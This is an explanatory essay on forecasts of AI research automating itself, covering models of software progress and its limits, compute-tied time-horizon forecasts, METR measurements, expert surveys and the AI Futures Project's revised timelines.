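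The value of r matters most. The distance to the limit hardly affects progress in a typical first year, but it caps progress in extreme ones. If r starts at 3.6, software reaches or nearly reaches the limit within a year, so that year brings about 6, 11 or 16 years of progress, depending on where the limit is.

Davidson and Houlden's median for r is largely a judgement. They adjust the computer vision estimate much as Eth and Davidson did, then lower it further because software will be closer to its limit by the time AI does all the research.

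The simulation includes duplicated work, harder ideas and a fixed supply of experiments. But it sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, so a shortage of experiments never caps the speed of research. It also leaves out the time people need to check the work. One variant adds the time needed to train each new model and gives almost the same results, because it lets AI use part of its gains to shorten the training runs. If training runs can't get shorter than some minimum, as in Ord's argument, that variant predicts progress that is too fast.

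Automation has also arrived more gradually than the main simulation assumes. A second variant increases AI's contribution over five years and puts the chance of ten years of progress in one year at 32%. This figure is partly due to the variant's higher starting r and more distant limit.

### How far away the limit is

Effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) has grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a limit 6–16 years away means training could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient.

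Forethought gets this range by comparing AI training with human learning. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ calculations in a lifetime of learning, and Forethought assumes in its simulation that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10²⁸. Both numbers are rough, so the gap could be anything from a hundredfold to a millionfold.

It is harder to estimate how much more efficiently than humans an AI could learn. The largest factor in the estimate comes from a rule of thumb that language models need about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses but, at one data point per second, takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years. If the rule applied to brains, a better-trained one could do as well with up to 100,000 times less computation. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that brains may follow a quite different rule. They multiply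 this gain by guesses for six others, such as better teaching material and faster communication between AI workers. The product is between 10⁴ and 10¹⁴, but they lower the upper end to 10¹⁰ because some of the gains may overlap.

How r behaves on the way to the limit is just as uncertain. It could stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the best possible, or fall much earlier because further gains need enormous experiments.

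A recent AI-generated proof gives an exact limit for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which AI models spend most of their computation on. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and later researchers got it down to about 2.37. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4 is achievable, and other researchers have reproduced the result. In November it released a proof that no lower exponent is possible, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

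The best known exponent for matrix multiplication had barely moved from 2.37 in more than three decades, but AI reached 9/4 within weeks of first getting well below 2.37. The plateau was a delay, though it could easily have been mistaken for the limit.

The November proof also shows that n-by-n matrices of any size require at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, this minimum is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method, so the proof still allows a 2,000-fold saving. For matrices with fewer than about 600 rows, an older minimum of roughly 2.5n² is higher.

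Practical methods are still far from this floor. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) constructed an explicit algorithm whose exponent can be made arbitrarily close to 9/4, but called it "galactic" because its constants are enormous. Developers can also design models that multiply fewer or smaller matrices, or accept approximate results. We can therefore infer little about the limit for AI software as a whole from a hard floor for one operation.

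### Progress tied to chips

Davidson and Houlden hold chips fixed and let AI do the research. By contrast, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute. Extra AI workers therefore contribute nothing, and the assumption itself rules out self-sustaining acceleration.

They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time. In their model:

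growth of time horizon = γ(1 + r) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. They estimate γ at about 0.45. The r is there because more compute also allows more experiments that improve algorithms. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon.

OpenAI's spending plans implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because more of the remaining progress would have to happen after compute growth slows.

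Including human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The shape of the curve relating time horizon to training compute matters more. In two families of language models, time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute but leveled off slightly at the highest compute levels. If that leveling off is real, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

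AI progress has already outpaced this forecast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, AI would have reached a work week in about mid-2028, or later if progress had slowed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, AI will be able to finish one-month tasks in mid-2027.

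METR has changed its tasks, so the old and new figures aren't perfectly comparable. But under the formula, the horizon can grow almost twice as fast only if compute does too, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Something else must have contributed, whether AI's own work, better training methods or a larger share of compute for research. The original paper predicted that automation would speed up progress substantially once the horizon reached tens of hours, which is about its current length.

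### What the surveys expected

In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting general events. They asked how likely it was that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

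The survey had no model of its own, so each participant decided which negative feedbacks mattered. Both groups thought that the supply of computing power was unlikely to accelerate greatly, and that improvements made after the main training were the most likely to speed up.

METR also asked how the odds would change if AI outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Such evidence would therefore resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts surveyed thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. These medians are only suggestive, because the survey had just 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

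The threefold acceleration has not happened, but 8% now looks low. Twice the old pace in 2027 and four times the old pace in 2028 would be enough, and METR estimates that Anthropic is already at about twice its earlier pace. (That estimate uses a later baseline than the survey did.)

A larger survey in the spring of 2026 also seems to have been too cautious. At the time, AI could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts, superforecasters and the public all expected this time horizon to reach between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year. If it also doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 7.5 hours by then, close to the eight hours that the median expert expected in 2030.

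### The turn toward 2027

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. The group's forecasts have since moved in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

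Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), after METR's assessment of Anthropic. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

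Their methods give these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's research judgment | July–September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July–December 2027 |
| Trend in automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Trend in reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |

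The full model includes limited experiment compute and ideas that get harder to find. The trends reflect a constraint only if it already shows in the data, so they would not account for a chip shortage that began to slow progress in 2027. They also mostly leave out the further acceleration that more automation would bring. All the dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Much of the evidence comes from one company, so the agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks. The forecasts depend most on METR's guess that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, which implies that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused only 44% of the acceleration, the factor is about 1.4.

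Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate means relying on a small set of extreme runs to predict what comes next. This is reasonable if the model was right and only its typical settings were too slow, but those runs could be badly wrong if the model left something out, such as a one-time increase in research compute. When the group also required the runs to show only a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predicted dates moved later.

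Other evidence suggests that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths inferred from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their internal work. At 80% success, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. METR's update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

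These weaknesses don't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, which already reflects them because it measures how fast the company's models improved. Research there sped up even though people still made most of the difficult choices. A superhuman AI researcher would have to make those choices itself, so poor judgment could delay its arrival by years even if AI keeps speeding up the rest of the work.
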